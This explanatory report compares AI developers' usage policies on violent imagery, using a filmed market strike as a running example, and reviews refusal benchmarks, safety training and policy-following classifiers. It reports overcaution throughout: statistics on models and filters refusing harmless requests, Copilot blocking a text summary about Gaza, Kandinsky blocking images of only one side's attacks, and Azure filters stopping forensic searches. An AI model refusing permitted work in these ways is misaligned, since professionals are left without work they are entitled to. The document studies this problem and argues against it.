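Anthropic had removed the old wording by the version of 12 November 2026, but may have done so in an earlier one. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) lists three versions after the one of 6 June 2024, dated 26 June 2024, 15 September 2025 and 12 November 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of that year's changes as clarifications of existing rules.

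The change to the high-risk list affects publishing more than analysis. Under the 2024 rules, a newsroom that used Claude to automatically write and publish captions had to have a qualified professional review them, and had to disclose its use of AI. Anthropic no longer requires either, which leaves only the newsroom's own rules on accuracy and on referring graphic material to a senior editor.

### Other Anthropic rules that investigators may run into

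A description of violence that the gore rule allows can still break another part of the policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans depicting sex acts, and that section makes no exception for evidence. An investigator who needs an accurate written record of a filmed rape could therefore break the rule on explicit content even if the request satisfies the rule on sexual violence. Asking about the uniforms, the room and the voices would be safer, and is closer to what the Centre for Information Resilience does.

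Anthropic also bans using Claude to track people without their consent, including by using facial recognition on material already collected. It bans using biometric data to sort people by race or religion, so someone trying to show that the market strike was part of a campaign against one ethnic group could not use Claude to infer the victims' ethnicity from their faces.

The surveillance section does not prohibit journalism unless the journalism is for one of the purposes the section bans. It is therefore unclear whether a reporter may match a soldier's face across two videos, which is both journalism and facial recognition without consent. Human rights investigators have an even weaker claim to the exception, because the section names journalists, courts and law enforcement agencies but not them.

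Prosecutors may use Claude for some legal research and analysis, but Claude may not make or suggest the decision to investigate or charge anyone. For example, it could help a war-crimes prosecutor build a timeline of a strike, but it could not advise on whether to charge the commander.

As Rijo points out, Anthropic used to enforce its policy when it learned of a violation and now does so when it suspects one, though it has added warnings and limits to the possible penalties. This could worry an archivist who uploads hundreds of violent clips a week. But the policy now states that hitting an automatic block does not in itself mean a user has broken the rules. The programmes it names for adjusting those blocks cover cybersecurity and the life sciences, not disturbing footage.

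### Google's rules for Gemini

Google, which owns YouTube, has a similar exception in its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy. The December 2024 version banned content that facilitates or incites violence, but Google could make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where a substantial public benefit outweighed the harm.

In 2025, Google's guidelines for the Gemini app were more specific about gore. Gemini was not supposed to describe or depict sensational, shocking or gratuitous violence, real or fictional, including excessive blood, gore or injuries. Google said it took educational, documentary, artistic and scientific uses into account.

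The word "excessive" is awkward for pathologists because they want a full list of the wounds on a body, which is more than a news audience needs. The Gemini guidelines also applied the same test to descriptions as to pictures, whereas OpenAI treats work on supplied material more leniently. Gemini users who wanted a detailed account of an injury therefore depended more on the model recognising their purpose.

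### The market clip under the developers' rules

An editor might ask each company's model to describe the market clip and then to create a realistic reconstruction of the strike. The table shows how the written rules apply to these requests, assuming the editor doesn't ask the model to identify anyone. It doesn't cover how the models actually respond.

| Rules | Describing the clip | Generating a realistic reconstruction |
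|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Allowed as work on supplied material | Allowed for news or history; without a suitable context, no extreme gore |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Allowed if it does not promote, trivialise or glorify the violence | Same condition, and it must not mislead people about the strike |
| Google, 2024–25 | Allowed if it is not gratuitous or sensational, with room for documentary purposes | Same test, and it must not deceive people |

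The description is fairly easy to justify under all of these rules. Whether the reconstruction can be justified depends much more on how the editor means to use it. If it shows the two bodies where they really fell and the newspaper clearly labels it as generated, OpenAI's exception for news should cover it, and Anthropic's rules shouldn't prevent Claude from writing the scene or the code for a 3D model. If someone adds ten more bodies and passes the result off as footage, the main objection is that it is false, and Anthropic's ban on misleading content about events applies even if the fake shows no blood.

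A rule against gore alone would handle these cases badly, because it could block an honest reconstruction of a bloody strike and allow a fake that shows only a different army's badge on an intact uniform. A developer who wants to prevent fake evidence has to consider what the image is presented as showing. The model often lacks that information, because the user may add the false caption after leaving the chat.

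The editor can avoid much of the difficulty by asking for less realism. An overhead plan with outlines for the bodies can show where people stood and how far they were from the blast. It contains no gore, nobody is likely to mistake it for a photograph, and the relatives don't have to see an invented version of the wounds.

If the newspaper publishes a realistic video, it must also follow the platform's rules. YouTube bans dramatised violence when viewers don't get enough context to know that it isn't real, and it is more likely to age-restrict scenes with human actors than animated ones. Viewers may not be able to tell that a photorealistic generated video of the strike has no actors.

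## How do AI models respond to violent images in tests?

The written rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would generally let an editor ask for a description of the market clip. Some professionals still report refusals, and the case for giving them looser safeguards depends partly on how common those refusals are. In published tests, most recent models answer the majority of harmless requests that come with a disturbing picture. But the tests use simpler pictures and questions than an investigator would, and the most carefully controlled ones leave out the content filters that commercial developers add.

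### Harmless questions with harmful pictures

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, built a benchmark called VISAFE-EVAL to find out whether models refuse because of the picture or because of the words. They started with 472 harmful requests and put three types of question to each model:

- **Direct:** the harmful request itself, in words.
- **Safe:** an ordinary request that has nothing to do with the picture.
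- **Procedural:** a neutral request to list the steps of the activity in the picture.

The researchers tested each question under eight conditions: no image, a blank image, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a picture illustrating the harmful request, and three images of the request written out as text. This made about 11,300 tests for each of ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. The table gives the lowest and highest refusal rates among the ten.

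| Question | No image | Harmful picture | Harmful request written in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 79.2–99.6% | 67.8–99.5% | 67.8–98.8% |
| Safe | 0.9–6.1% | 3.5–41.6% | 10.6–59.9% |
| Procedural | – | 10.4–93.4% | 61.7–100% |

Nine of the ten models refused fewer than 26% of safe questions when the questions came with an unrelated harmful picture. Qwen3-VL-2B, the smallest model in the test, refused 42%. Every model refused more often with the picture than without it. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, went from 2% to 25%. An archivist would struggle to use a tool that refused a quarter of harmless requests.

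The models generally refused more often when an image contained the harmful request as text than when it illustrated the request. This was true of eight of the ten models with safe questions and all ten with procedural questions. Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mainly on text, including text that the model reads inside an image. If the same is true of real footage, a militia's threat painted on a wall could cause more refusals than the two bodies in the market clip.

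A model probably should decline to list the steps of a harmful activity, so the procedural refusals are not necessarily mistakes. The safe questions measure over-refusal better, but they are unlike professional requests, which are nearly always about the picture. Nobody asked these models to describe an injury or read the badge on a uniform. The harmful pictures came from an earlier safety benchmark or an image generator, and they illustrated forbidden requests rather than documenting real deaths.

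VISAFE-EVAL also leaves out commercial models. The researchers ran all ten models on their own machines, where no company filter checked uploads and no one monitored accounts. Their results therefore measure only trained refusal, one of the safeguards that could stop the market clip.

### What counts as a refusal?

Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025), in *DUAL-Bench*, did include commercial models among the 18 they tested. Their main test used one request, "Describe the image", with pictures of written instructions. Some instructions were harmful, such as how to make a bomb, and others were harmless counterparts, such as how to make a cake. AI judges then sorted the responses to produce three measures:

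- **Refusal rate:** the share of requests that the model declined, either openly or by evading them.
- **Direct answer rate:** the share that it simply answered.
- **Safe completion rate:** the share of harmful images for which it did the harmless part of the task and warned about the rest.

| Model | Refused, harmless image | Refused, harmful image | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 70.4% | 0.2% |
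| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 0.1% | 14.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 13.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.7% | 70.3% | 0.7% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 differ enough that a newsroom may learn little about a new model from a complaint about its predecessor. Ren and colleagues attribute the differences between developers' models to each company's safety policies and training. Model size doesn't explain them.

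Whether the 70% is a problem depends on what the model should have done, and the researchers distinguish their refusal rate from an over-refusal rate. They think the ideal response to a harmful image describes features such as the font, layout and background, warns the user, and leaves out the dangerous details. That would be useless to a war-crimes investigator who needs an exact transcript of the threat on the wall. OpenAI's rule on user-supplied material also points towards giving the transcript. A model could therefore score highly on safe completion without giving the investigator the transcript.

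Judges can also mistake other failures for refusals. GPT-4.1 sometimes followed a harmless instruction written in the picture instead of describing the picture, and the judge recorded a refusal. Loosening the model's safeguards wouldn't have produced a description.

### Photographs of corpses and accidents

The published test closest to professional footage comes from research on emotion. In *Visual Affect Analysis*, Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026) asked models which emotion each of 1,676 images would cause in an average viewer. The images came from three collections that psychologists use to provoke feelings, two of photographs and one of AI-generated images.

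Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked 88 of the images. These included corpses, accident victims, a bloodied child and a dog with exposed entrails, as well as sexual images. GPT-4.1 blocked 34, all of them because of nudity or sex. The newer models GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash blocked none.

The 88 blocked images are only 5% of the total, but Gemini 2.5 Flash must have blocked a much higher share of the violent ones, since happiness was the strongest emotion for more than half of the photographs in each collection. The researchers had told the model to act as an affective scientist, but this professional context didn't prevent the blocks. They attribute the blocks to content filtering in the companies' interfaces, so the model may not have been able to take that context into account.

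The results for the newer models tested are encouraging for professionals, but the models only had to return one word or a number. A pathologist wants a full description of each wound, which an output filter could still block. Google and OpenAI have since released even newer models.

Even a low refusal rate can distort a collection. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label thousands of TikTok videos as harmful or harmless. Google's filters refused 1.1% of them, and the researchers warn that this undercounts the most explicit harms. At that rate, an archive of 10,000 videos would lack about 110 descriptions, probably including some for its most important evidence. The refusal rate could well be higher for an archive of killings than for TikTok videos.

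Filters also make mistakes on ordinary pictures. In *Bridging vision language model (VLM) evaluation gaps* (2025), Gemini left 2% of tasks unanswered although the researchers used only standard images. The researchers could adjust the safety settings for text, but Google let only customers with higher-tier accounts change those for images.

The Bangladesh Protest Archive, which includes footage of live fire directed at protesters, is a counterexample from real work. Eron and colleagues describe Gemini's errors in some detail and don't mention any refusals. They weren't testing for refusals, though, so this is only weak evidence that refusals were rare. The University of Catania study of gunshot wounds also reported no refusals, but it had no way of recording them.

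No one appears to have published a systematic test of commercial models on the footage that editors, archivists, pathologists and investigators handle, using the questions these professionals would ask. It is therefore unproven that models often refuse this work. The available tests make frequent refusals doubtful for newer models, especially for short and simple questions, but can't rule them out.

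### How signal detection separates caution from judgment

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied signal detection theory to refusals in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*. The theory describes how people and machines make yes-or-no decisions from uncertain evidence, and developers can use it to calculate how much unsafe compliance they would accept by making a model less cautious.

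Imagine that the model gives every request a suspicion score and refuses those above a threshold. The scores of harmless requests form a bell curve. Harmful requests form another bell curve of the same width, further up the scale, but the two overlap. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

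The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A share of 50% gives 0, higher shares give positive numbers and lower shares give negative ones.

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones. The z values are 1.28 and −0.84, so d′ is 1.28 + 0.84, or about 2.12. The developer then loosens the threshold until the model refuses only 5% of harmless requests, which has a z value of −1.64. The curves haven't moved, so d′ is still 2.12. The z value for harmful requests is now 2.12 − 1.64 = 0.48, a refusal rate of about 68%.

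| | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20% | 90% | 2.12 |
| Looser threshold | 5% | 68% | 2.12 |
| Better discrimination | 5% | 90% | 2.93 |

Changing the threshold always makes one of the two errors more common, so the developer can reach the last row only by making the model better at telling the requests apart.

A looser threshold may still be worthwhile. If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, the change in the example lets the model answer 1,485 more harmless requests and about 22 more harmful ones. That might be reasonable if the harmful requests are for gruesome descriptions of a corpse the user can already see, but it would be terrible if they were for the home addresses of people who witnessed the strike.

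Real models show the same trade-off. When Zhang and colleagues gave models requests without images, Qwen3-VL-32B refused 97% of the harmful ones and 41% of the harmless ones. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking refused 71% and 6%. A newsroom that looked only at over-refusal would conclude that Kimi had much better judgment, but d′ is about 2.13 for both. Kimi was simply more willing to answer. (The harmless requests were worded to sound risky, so both models would probably refuse fewer everyday requests.)

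A model's threshold can also shift for reasons unrelated to an image's content, so Zhang and colleagues reject the conclusion that refusal depends mainly on text.

The calculation assumes that suspicion scores form two neat curves of equal width, which may not be true of real scores. The value of d′ also depends on which requests the researchers choose. A model might easily tell a bomb recipe from a cake recipe but be unable to tell whether a request about a corpse comes from a pathologist.

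### Training on pairs of images

One way to help a model tell safe requests from unsafe ones is to train it on examples where the image determines whether it should answer. *ContraSafe-VL* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a training set of 53,101 examples that includes 10,115 pairs. Each pair has the same question with two different images, and the question is safe to answer with only one of them. For example, a question about which attachments to use for shooting a group of people from a long distance is safe if the image shows a camera, but not if it shows a rifle.

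The researchers used an AI model to write questions that seemed harmless without a picture. They then edited images to make some safe combinations of question and image unsafe, and some unsafe combinations safe. If they had edited in only one direction, a model could have learned that any picture with signs of editing is dangerous. Three AI judges voted on whether each combination was safe, and the researchers kept an original and its edited version only if the two received opposite labels.

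Ordinary preference training gives a model two responses to the same request and teaches it to favour the better one. Wu and colleagues added a second exercise that keeps the question and response the same but changes the image. The model learns to score the response higher when it suits the image. For example, a refusal should score higher when the image shows a rifle, and helpful advice should score higher when it shows a camera.

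Researchers trained three open models and measured safety as the average share of harmless responses across eight sets of unsafe requests. The scores rose from 71.5% to 96.9% for Qwen2-VL-7B, from 80.8% to 96.9% for InternVL3.5-8B, and from 92.0% to 96.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The models' general abilities changed little.

These gains came from two rounds of training, both on ContraSafe-VL. The first round, which taught the models to imitate good responses, raised Qwen2-VL-7B's score to 87.1% but slightly lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's, to 90.5%. In the second round, ContraSafe-VL led to slightly higher safety scores and less over-refusal than other safety datasets, though the best alternative came within about 1.5 points each time. Every version had already gone through the first round on ContraSafe-VL, so the comparison doesn't show how well the other datasets would do alone. When the researchers removed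 the image pairs from Qwen2-VL-7B's training, the balance between the two errors got worse, which suggests that the pairs themselves helped.

The amount of training data also affected both errors in Qwen2-VL-7B:

| Training examples | Safety score | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 87.9% | 4.1% |
| 20,000 | 95.9% | 8.9% |
| All 53,101 | 96.9% | 6.3% |

As the number of training examples rose from 1,000 to 20,000, the model became safer but also refused more harmless requests, so at least part of the change looks like greater caution. With the full set, it became slightly safer and refused fewer harmless requests, as one would expect if it had become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. But Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such safety training can leave a model refusing more harmless requests than it did before training. A newsroom using the original model might therefore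 find the safer version more frustrating.

The method also depends on the AI judges' labels. If the judges labeled a request to describe every wound on a body as unsafe, training on their votes would teach the model to refuse that request even when it comes from a pathologist. A pathologist and someone who enjoys gore could also upload the same photograph with the same question. Pairs of images can't teach a model to tell these two people apart, because it would need information about the user.

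### Refusals that professionals report

Individual complaints can show what kind of work gets blocked and sometimes which safeguard blocked it, but not how often models refuse, because people rarely write about requests that worked.

In *Silenced by Design*, El Touny (2026) describes asking Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an article and a report about the use of AI in the war in Gaza. Copilot refused, citing "blocked content", and refused again when El Touny tried later. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok summarised the material without any warning. El Touny suggests that bloody pictures in the article may have contributed to the refusal, but the request was for a summary of text. The wording of the refusal and El Touny's interpretation suggest a block that Microsoft set up outside the model, but the evidence doesn't show whether it was a content filter or an instruction to the model. Copilot's later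 explanation doesn't settle this, since a model may not have access to the reason a separate filter intervened.

Two cases involving historical research appear in Times Higher Education. In *The humanities must have a role in overseeing AI ‘censorship’*, Waddington and de Blacquiere-Clarkson report that researchers tried to use an AI system to make a poster for a conference titled "GenAI and Genocide Studies". The system flagged the word "genocide" and suggested "G Studies". A check on the request's wording is the most likely cause, but the article doesn't identify which part of the system was responsible. In the other case, Gemini Advanced stopped partway through digitising a Nazi document, with a message that it couldn't complete the task. An output filter, a trained refusal or an ordinary technical fault could have caused this.

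In *Azure AI Foundry Agent*, a complaint on Microsoft's support forum, JDA (2026) makes clear which layer blocked the response. JDA writes on behalf of a forensic engineering firm that built a search tool for its case files on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. When staff searched for forklift accidents, Azure's violence filter stopped the response because of the factual descriptions of what had happened. The firm had already set the filter to what it understood to be the minimum. Asking the model to use clinical language helped only partly, because the filter also reacted to the files that the search retrieved.

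A Microsoft moderator replied that this was expected behaviour. Customers could go below the minimum only with Microsoft's approval, and there was no public application form. The moderator suggested summarising the files first, or giving the model only details such as the type of equipment and the findings. That might work for a forklift search, but an investigator who replaced witnesses' descriptions of the market strike with general categories would lose much of the evidence.

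These cases all involve words rather than disturbing footage, but they show why better-trained models may not be enough. VISAFE-EVAL and ContraSafe-VL measure how open models behave without external filters. The engineering firm's problem was caused by a filter, so its staff would have seen an error message even if the model's judgment had been perfect.

Microsoft now lets administrators allow selected staff, such as investigators or legal reviewers, to turn off protection against harmful content for a single conversation in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. This applies only to text responses, and the image filters stay on. A war-crimes investigator could discuss the market strike more freely, but the image filters could still block a frame from the video.

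## Which professional practices can AI rules adopt?

The professions described so far mostly regulate what people do with an image rather than the image itself. The same picture falls under different rules depending on whether someone wants to view it, analyse it, identify what it shows or publish it. An editor may watch footage that the newsroom will never publish, and an expert could study Dale Earnhardt's autopsy photographs without giving the newspaper copies. Investigators may tell a court exactly where someone stood while filming but tell the public only the district.

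AI developers can adopt this approach without checking anyone's identity, because the task is usually clear from the request. A model can identify a request for a list of wounds, a stranger's name or a fake video, even if it can't verify that the user is a pathologist. If a plain list of wounds does little harm whoever receives it, users don't need to show a medical licence to get one. Identity checks are worthwhile only for tasks that are valuable to some users but dangerous to allow for others.

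A filter that scores only the image gives the market clip the same severity score whether the user wants to blur the bodies or add triumphant music.

### Seven requests about the market clip

The table suggests a default for each request when the model knows nothing about the user.

| Request | Benefit | Who could be harmed | What the model adds | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe and translate the speech | Editors, archivists and relatives learn what people said | Anyone whose name a speaker mentions | The meaning of words the user can already play | Do it in full and mark unclear words |
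| Describe the injuries | Pathologists get a record; others can avoid looking | The families of the dead, if the account is mocking | An orderly account of what is visible | Do it in neutral language |
| Blur faces and wounds | Protects bystanders and viewers | People who mistake the copy for the original | Nothing; it removes information | Do it on a labelled copy |
| Work out the location | Helps to prove what happened | The person who filmed, and residents | A place the user may not have known | Name the public place, but not a home or the camera's position |
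| Identify a bystander | Investigators find a witness; relatives find a missing person | The bystander and their family | A name, or a link to other footage | Describe the person, but don't name or match them |
| Make a celebratory edit | Almost none for these professions | The victims' families, and people the attackers want to frighten or recruit | Praise and emphasis | Decline, and offer a neutral edit |
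| Make a photorealistic reconstruction | Shows what no camera recorded | The public, and anyone the scene wrongly accuses | Invented details that look like a recording | Offer a plan or an obviously artificial scene |

Describing injuries is probably the most debatable of the permissive defaults, since someone who enjoys gore could also request a description. But that person already has the video, which is more graphic than any neutral description. A refusal would hinder the pathologist far more than the gore enthusiast.

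Some professional practices also suit a model that can't identify its user. News agencies choose the least graphic picture that serves the purpose. Similarly, a model that only has to find the street name can read the signs without describing the wounds. Investigators separate what they saw from what they concluded. A model can likewise report that a man lies motionless with blood on his shirt, and separately add that he may be dead. The US National Archives asks researchers why a drawing or description would not be enough. When the answer would change its response, a model could ask a similar question, such as whether the user needs to know where the strike happened or where the person filming stood.

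Public archives also give reasons when they refuse a request. *From Rogue to Safe AI* (Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, 2025) tested eight language models on 322 requests that would violate the laws of war. Most models refused most of the requests, and a standard written instruction made most models' refusals more informative. An explanation matters more when only part of a request is a problem. For example, an investigator who learns that the model withheld only a bystander's name can still use the rest of its answer.

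### Where analysis adds risk

OpenAI is lenient about supplied material because a user who already has the content gains little extra power to do harm. This can be tested by comparing what the user could do before and after the model's answer. The transcript, the injury description and the blurred copy fairly clearly add little power to do harm.

Identification often fails the test. If a soldier in the clip has a legible name on his uniform, reading it out tells the user nothing they couldn't learn by pausing the video. But matching his face to a wedding photograph could reveal his name, his relatives and his home town. Both tasks are analysis of the supplied frame, so a rule that permits "analysis" in general is too broad. The danger is greater for bystanders, because an army that wants to silence witnesses may already have the video and lack only their names. A wrong match would send the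 army after someone who wasn't there.

The default makes the model less useful to the man who wants to know whether his brother is in the clip. The model could still tell him that someone in a green jacket leaves by the north gate at 1:40, which he could have found by watching, but he would have to recognise his brother himself.

Location is harder to judge because the harm depends on what the model locates. If the whole town knows that a strike hit the market, naming the market endangers hardly anyone. But the angle of the shot might show that the camera was at a particular third-floor window, and the person who lives there may be the only one who filmed the strike. Investigators sometimes need the camera's position to verify the video. If a rule applies to every user, it can't allow the model to tell investigators the position and forbid it to tell the army.

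The added-risk argument is weakest when someone processes footage at scale. Describing one protester in one clip reveals almost nothing new. But if a person needs ten minutes to watch and log a clip, an archive of 10,000 clips would take about 1,667 hours, or 42 weeks of full-time work. That workload protects people in the footage from anyone without a large staff. Once a model has described every clip, a user can search for a red backpack and follow its owner from one demonstration to the next without asking for a name.

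The US Supreme Court considered a similar problem with paper records in 1989, when journalists asked for the FBI's summary of a man's criminal record. They argued that the individual entries were already public. The court decided that a compiled file threatened his privacy in a way that records scattered across courthouses and police stations did not.

For large collections, a sensible default would let users search for objects, places and events, but treat following one private person across clips as identification. This would obstruct some legitimate work, such as tracing one police officer through footage of several shootings. It would also require the developer to consider requests together, because a user could single someone out through a series of questions that each reveal little, such as asking for the street, then the time of day, then everyone who came out of a certain door.

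The argument also doesn't cover the celebratory edit. Slow motion, music and a caption praising the pilots give the user no new facts or ability to find anyone. The harm comes from what the edit expresses and who will see it. Developers therefore need a separate rule against glorifying violence, like the one in Anthropic's policy, that applies regardless of how much information the model adds.

### What image generators did with the war in Ukraine

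When a model generates an image, it adds nearly everything in the picture. Makhortykh and Bareikytė (2025), in *Generic visuality of war?*, examined what two image generators added to scenes of Russia's war against Ukraine. They tested Midjourney, from the United States, and Kandinsky, which a majority state-owned Russian bank developed. In March 2024 they requested "a professional photo" of each of 41 Ukrainian towns and cities being attacked, occupied or liberated by either Russia or NATO.

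Midjourney produced an image for every request, including NATO attacks on Ukrainian cities, which never happened. When the researchers asked for cities that Russia had destroyed and occupied, such as Mariupol and Popasna, it drew attractive, undamaged places with Orthodox churches. Both models rarely showed people, and almost none of the pictures contained anyone dead or wounded, so a filter for gore would have passed nearly all of them, including the false ones.

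Kandinsky blocked 49% of the requests. It blocked every request for an image of a Russian attack but produced some images of NATO attacks. The researchers had already dropped prompts that named Ukraine as responsible, because Kandinsky rejected the word "Ukraine". Safeguards like these can distort the record too, since they let users generate images of only one side's violence.

The refusal rates are now mostly of historical interest, and each request could have produced a different picture on another day. But the errors matter to anyone reconstructing the market strike, because a generator that lacks information about a place fills the gap with something typical. Midjourney put snow-capped mountains behind cities in southern Ukraine, where there are none. An editor would notice a mountain but might overlook an extra doorway or a missing wall, either of which could change whether a soldier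 seems to have had a clear view of the stalls.

The table's default is cautious because a photorealistic generator has to fill in areas the evidence doesn't show. An investigator drawing a plan of the market can leave those areas blank and trace each outline to a frame or a measurement. An honest newspaper would label the generated image, but anyone who receives the file can crop the label off.

### Classifiers that read the rules

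Developers could train a model to follow these defaults, but a separate content filter might still block the clip. Traditional filters learn a fixed set of categories, so changing the rules means retraining them. A newer kind of classifier takes a written policy as input each time it runs, so a newsroom and a homework app could use the same classifier with different rules.

*LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of adjustable safety rules for images. Its policy has nine categories, such as violence and self-harm, and each lists what images "should not" and "can" contain. An operator changes the rules by moving a line from one list to the other. The classifier then returns a rating, a category and a short explanation.

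To test whether LlavaGuard used the policy it was given, the researchers took images that broke the default rules and changed the policy to allow the relevant category, so that the right answer changed from unsafe to safe. The published scores imply that the larger LlavaGuard model got about 89% of these cases right, while ImageGuard, a classifier that relied heavily on one fixed policy, got about 17%. Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision apparently got all of them right, but only because it labeled almost everything safe. It caught fewer than 1% of the images that did break the rules.

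Newsrooms need a much narrower exception than switching off a whole category, and later tests have been less encouraging. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) labelled 62 pairs of images under five policies, from one that allowed everything to one that prohibited kissing. They found that classifiers trained on a single policy performed badly under others and often became worse at following instructions in general.

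*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses rules closer to professional ones. Its "Journalism & Archive" policy allows real graphic violence in news or historical records but blocks violence from games and films. A policy for schools blocks both. The paper pairs 265 images with different policies to make 2,000 test cases. Its main score gives a model credit only when it judges the same image correctly under both a policy that allows the image and one that blocks it.

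| Model | Accuracy on single cases | Score for getting both policies right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57% | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68% | 46 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74% | 51 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78% | 72 |

The researchers trained their own classifier, PolicyShiftGuard-7B, on pairs of policies that gave opposite answers for the same image. Its lead is less clear on the journalism policy and others that differ from those in its first round of training. On these policies, Gemini was more accurate on single cases, at 78% to 70%, but PolicyShiftGuard still did better on the pairs. People who took the test averaged 89%.

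The journalism policy also has a weakness that better training won't fix. It depends on whether the image is a news or historical record, but a shaky phone video of a market may not look like one until a newspaper uses it. The same frame could appear in a war-crimes file and on a gore site. A rule based on the request would handle such cases better, but a classifier that sees only the image can't apply one.

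OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard has the opposite limitation, since it reads only text. It could check a request about the clip, or the model's answer, but not the clip itself. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it for subtle subjects where developers have few labelled examples and care more about explanations than speed. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that, when applying several policies at once, the larger version got every policy right for 46.3% of the texts, slightly more than the 43.2% for the much bigger GPT-5 reasoning model. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. OpenAI warns that the safeguard model's written reasoning may contain invented content or fail to reflect the policy, so a newsroom shouldn't treat it as a reliable record of why the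 model blocked something.

The model can also be too strict. In *BabelSafe* (2026), the smaller version wrongly flagged 27% of the harmless requests in one set, even though it was given the relevant rule.

Models have the most trouble with exceptions, which are common in professional rules. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 text conversations and asked which rules of a written policy each conversation broke. The simplest policies had about 16 independent rules. The next level added exceptions and conditions, for a total of about 29 rules. The table shows how often a model identified exactly the right set of broken rules.

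| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% |

An exact match is a strict standard, since a typical conversation broke about six rules and a filter may need to detect only one. Even so, the last row shows that the smaller model did far better when it checked one rule at a time, with the relevant exceptions already attached. It could apparently apply most of the rules individually but couldn't keep track of how they interacted.

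The researchers also found that models often applied an exception because one phrase suggested it, and missed other details that ruled it out. A filter with an exception for journalism might likewise apply it when a user merely mentions a news story. The defaults in the market table avoid this problem because they don't depend on the user's stated profession.

Several classifiers from 2026 read both text and images, so they can consider the request and the frame together:

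- **Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator.** Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, describe a small NVIDIA model that can judge a request, an image and the answer against a custom policy. It wrongly flagged 3% of harmless documents, diagrams and exam questions, and scanned documents caused most of the errors.
- **Shieldstral.** The classifier in *Shieldstral* (2026) takes each rule as a yes-or-no question, such as whether the content promotes violence, and returns a score between 0 and 1. Its F1 score was 83.8% on image-and-text safety tests.
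- **SingGuard.** Ant Group's model, described in *SingGuard* (2026), checks content against each rule in turn and names the one it broke. When the rules changed, it was right 74% of the time, compared with 65% for a general model of similar size.

A developer could turn the market table into a few short questions for such a classifier. Does the user want to know who a private person is? Does the answer praise the attack? Does the output look like a real recording of an event that nobody recorded? Each question concerns one act and can be answered without knowing whether the user is really a journalist.

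Video remains awkward because Nemotron accepts only one image at a time and no sound. Sampling the three-minute clip at one frame per second would produce 180 images, and checking them would take about 14 seconds at the 76 milliseconds per check that Singh and colleagues measured. This is fast enough for an editor, but the classifier would miss anything that became clear only from the soundtrack or from several frames together.

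### What written rules can't reproduce

Professional rules also work because people and institutions enforce them. A British doctor who misuses photographs of patients can lose the licence to practise, while someone who misuses a model may lose an account and simply open another. The contrast is sharpest for pathologists, because the UK and the US don't license journalists, archivists or human rights investigators. Employers and concern for reputation restrain those professionals instead, but a model has no connection with either.

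Colleagues also catch each other's mistakes. The Associated Press editors who discussed the photograph of the drowned father and daughter could disagree, ask the photographer a question and change their minds. A developer can have a second model check the first one's answer, but models with similar training may miss the same mistakes. Neither model can phone people at the market to ask whether the army warned them to leave.

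An editor also has a fair idea of who will see a picture and when. A model's context may show that it is running inside a newsroom's software, but it usually doesn't show where the user will send the result. This is a reason to be stricter about output that can mislead people on its own, such as a realistic video, than about a list of timestamps that is useless without the clip.

Courts can attach conditions to access and enforce them. A Florida judge who lets someone see autopsy photographs can rely on an official to supervise the viewing, and can punish anyone who disobeys. A model can make its answer conditional on a user's promise not to publish a witness's address, but it can't enforce the promise. Its default behavior toward unknown users should therefore be acceptable even if they are lying.

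### Limits that a good purpose doesn't lift

With child sexual abuse material, the law regulates the image itself. Possessing it is a crime in most countries, and working as a journalist or researcher gives no general permission to collect it. In the United States, the journalist Lawrence Matthews said he had sent and received such images while researching a story. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 2000 and rejected his argument that the First Amendment protected him. English law allows a defence of "legitimate reason", but judges have been sceptical even of academics who say they needed the images for research. The defence also gives no permission in advance, because the accused has to raise it after being charged.

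For such an image, every row of the market table would have the same default. The model should not describe, transcribe, edit or generate it, whoever asks. But the definition of such an image has to be precise. The famous 1972 photograph of Phan Thi Kim Phuc shows a naked, badly burned girl running from a napalm attack in Vietnam. Facebook removed it in 2016 under its rules on nudity and restored it after protests. An AI developer with an imprecise definition could make the same mistake if the blast in the market had torn off the wounded child's clothes.

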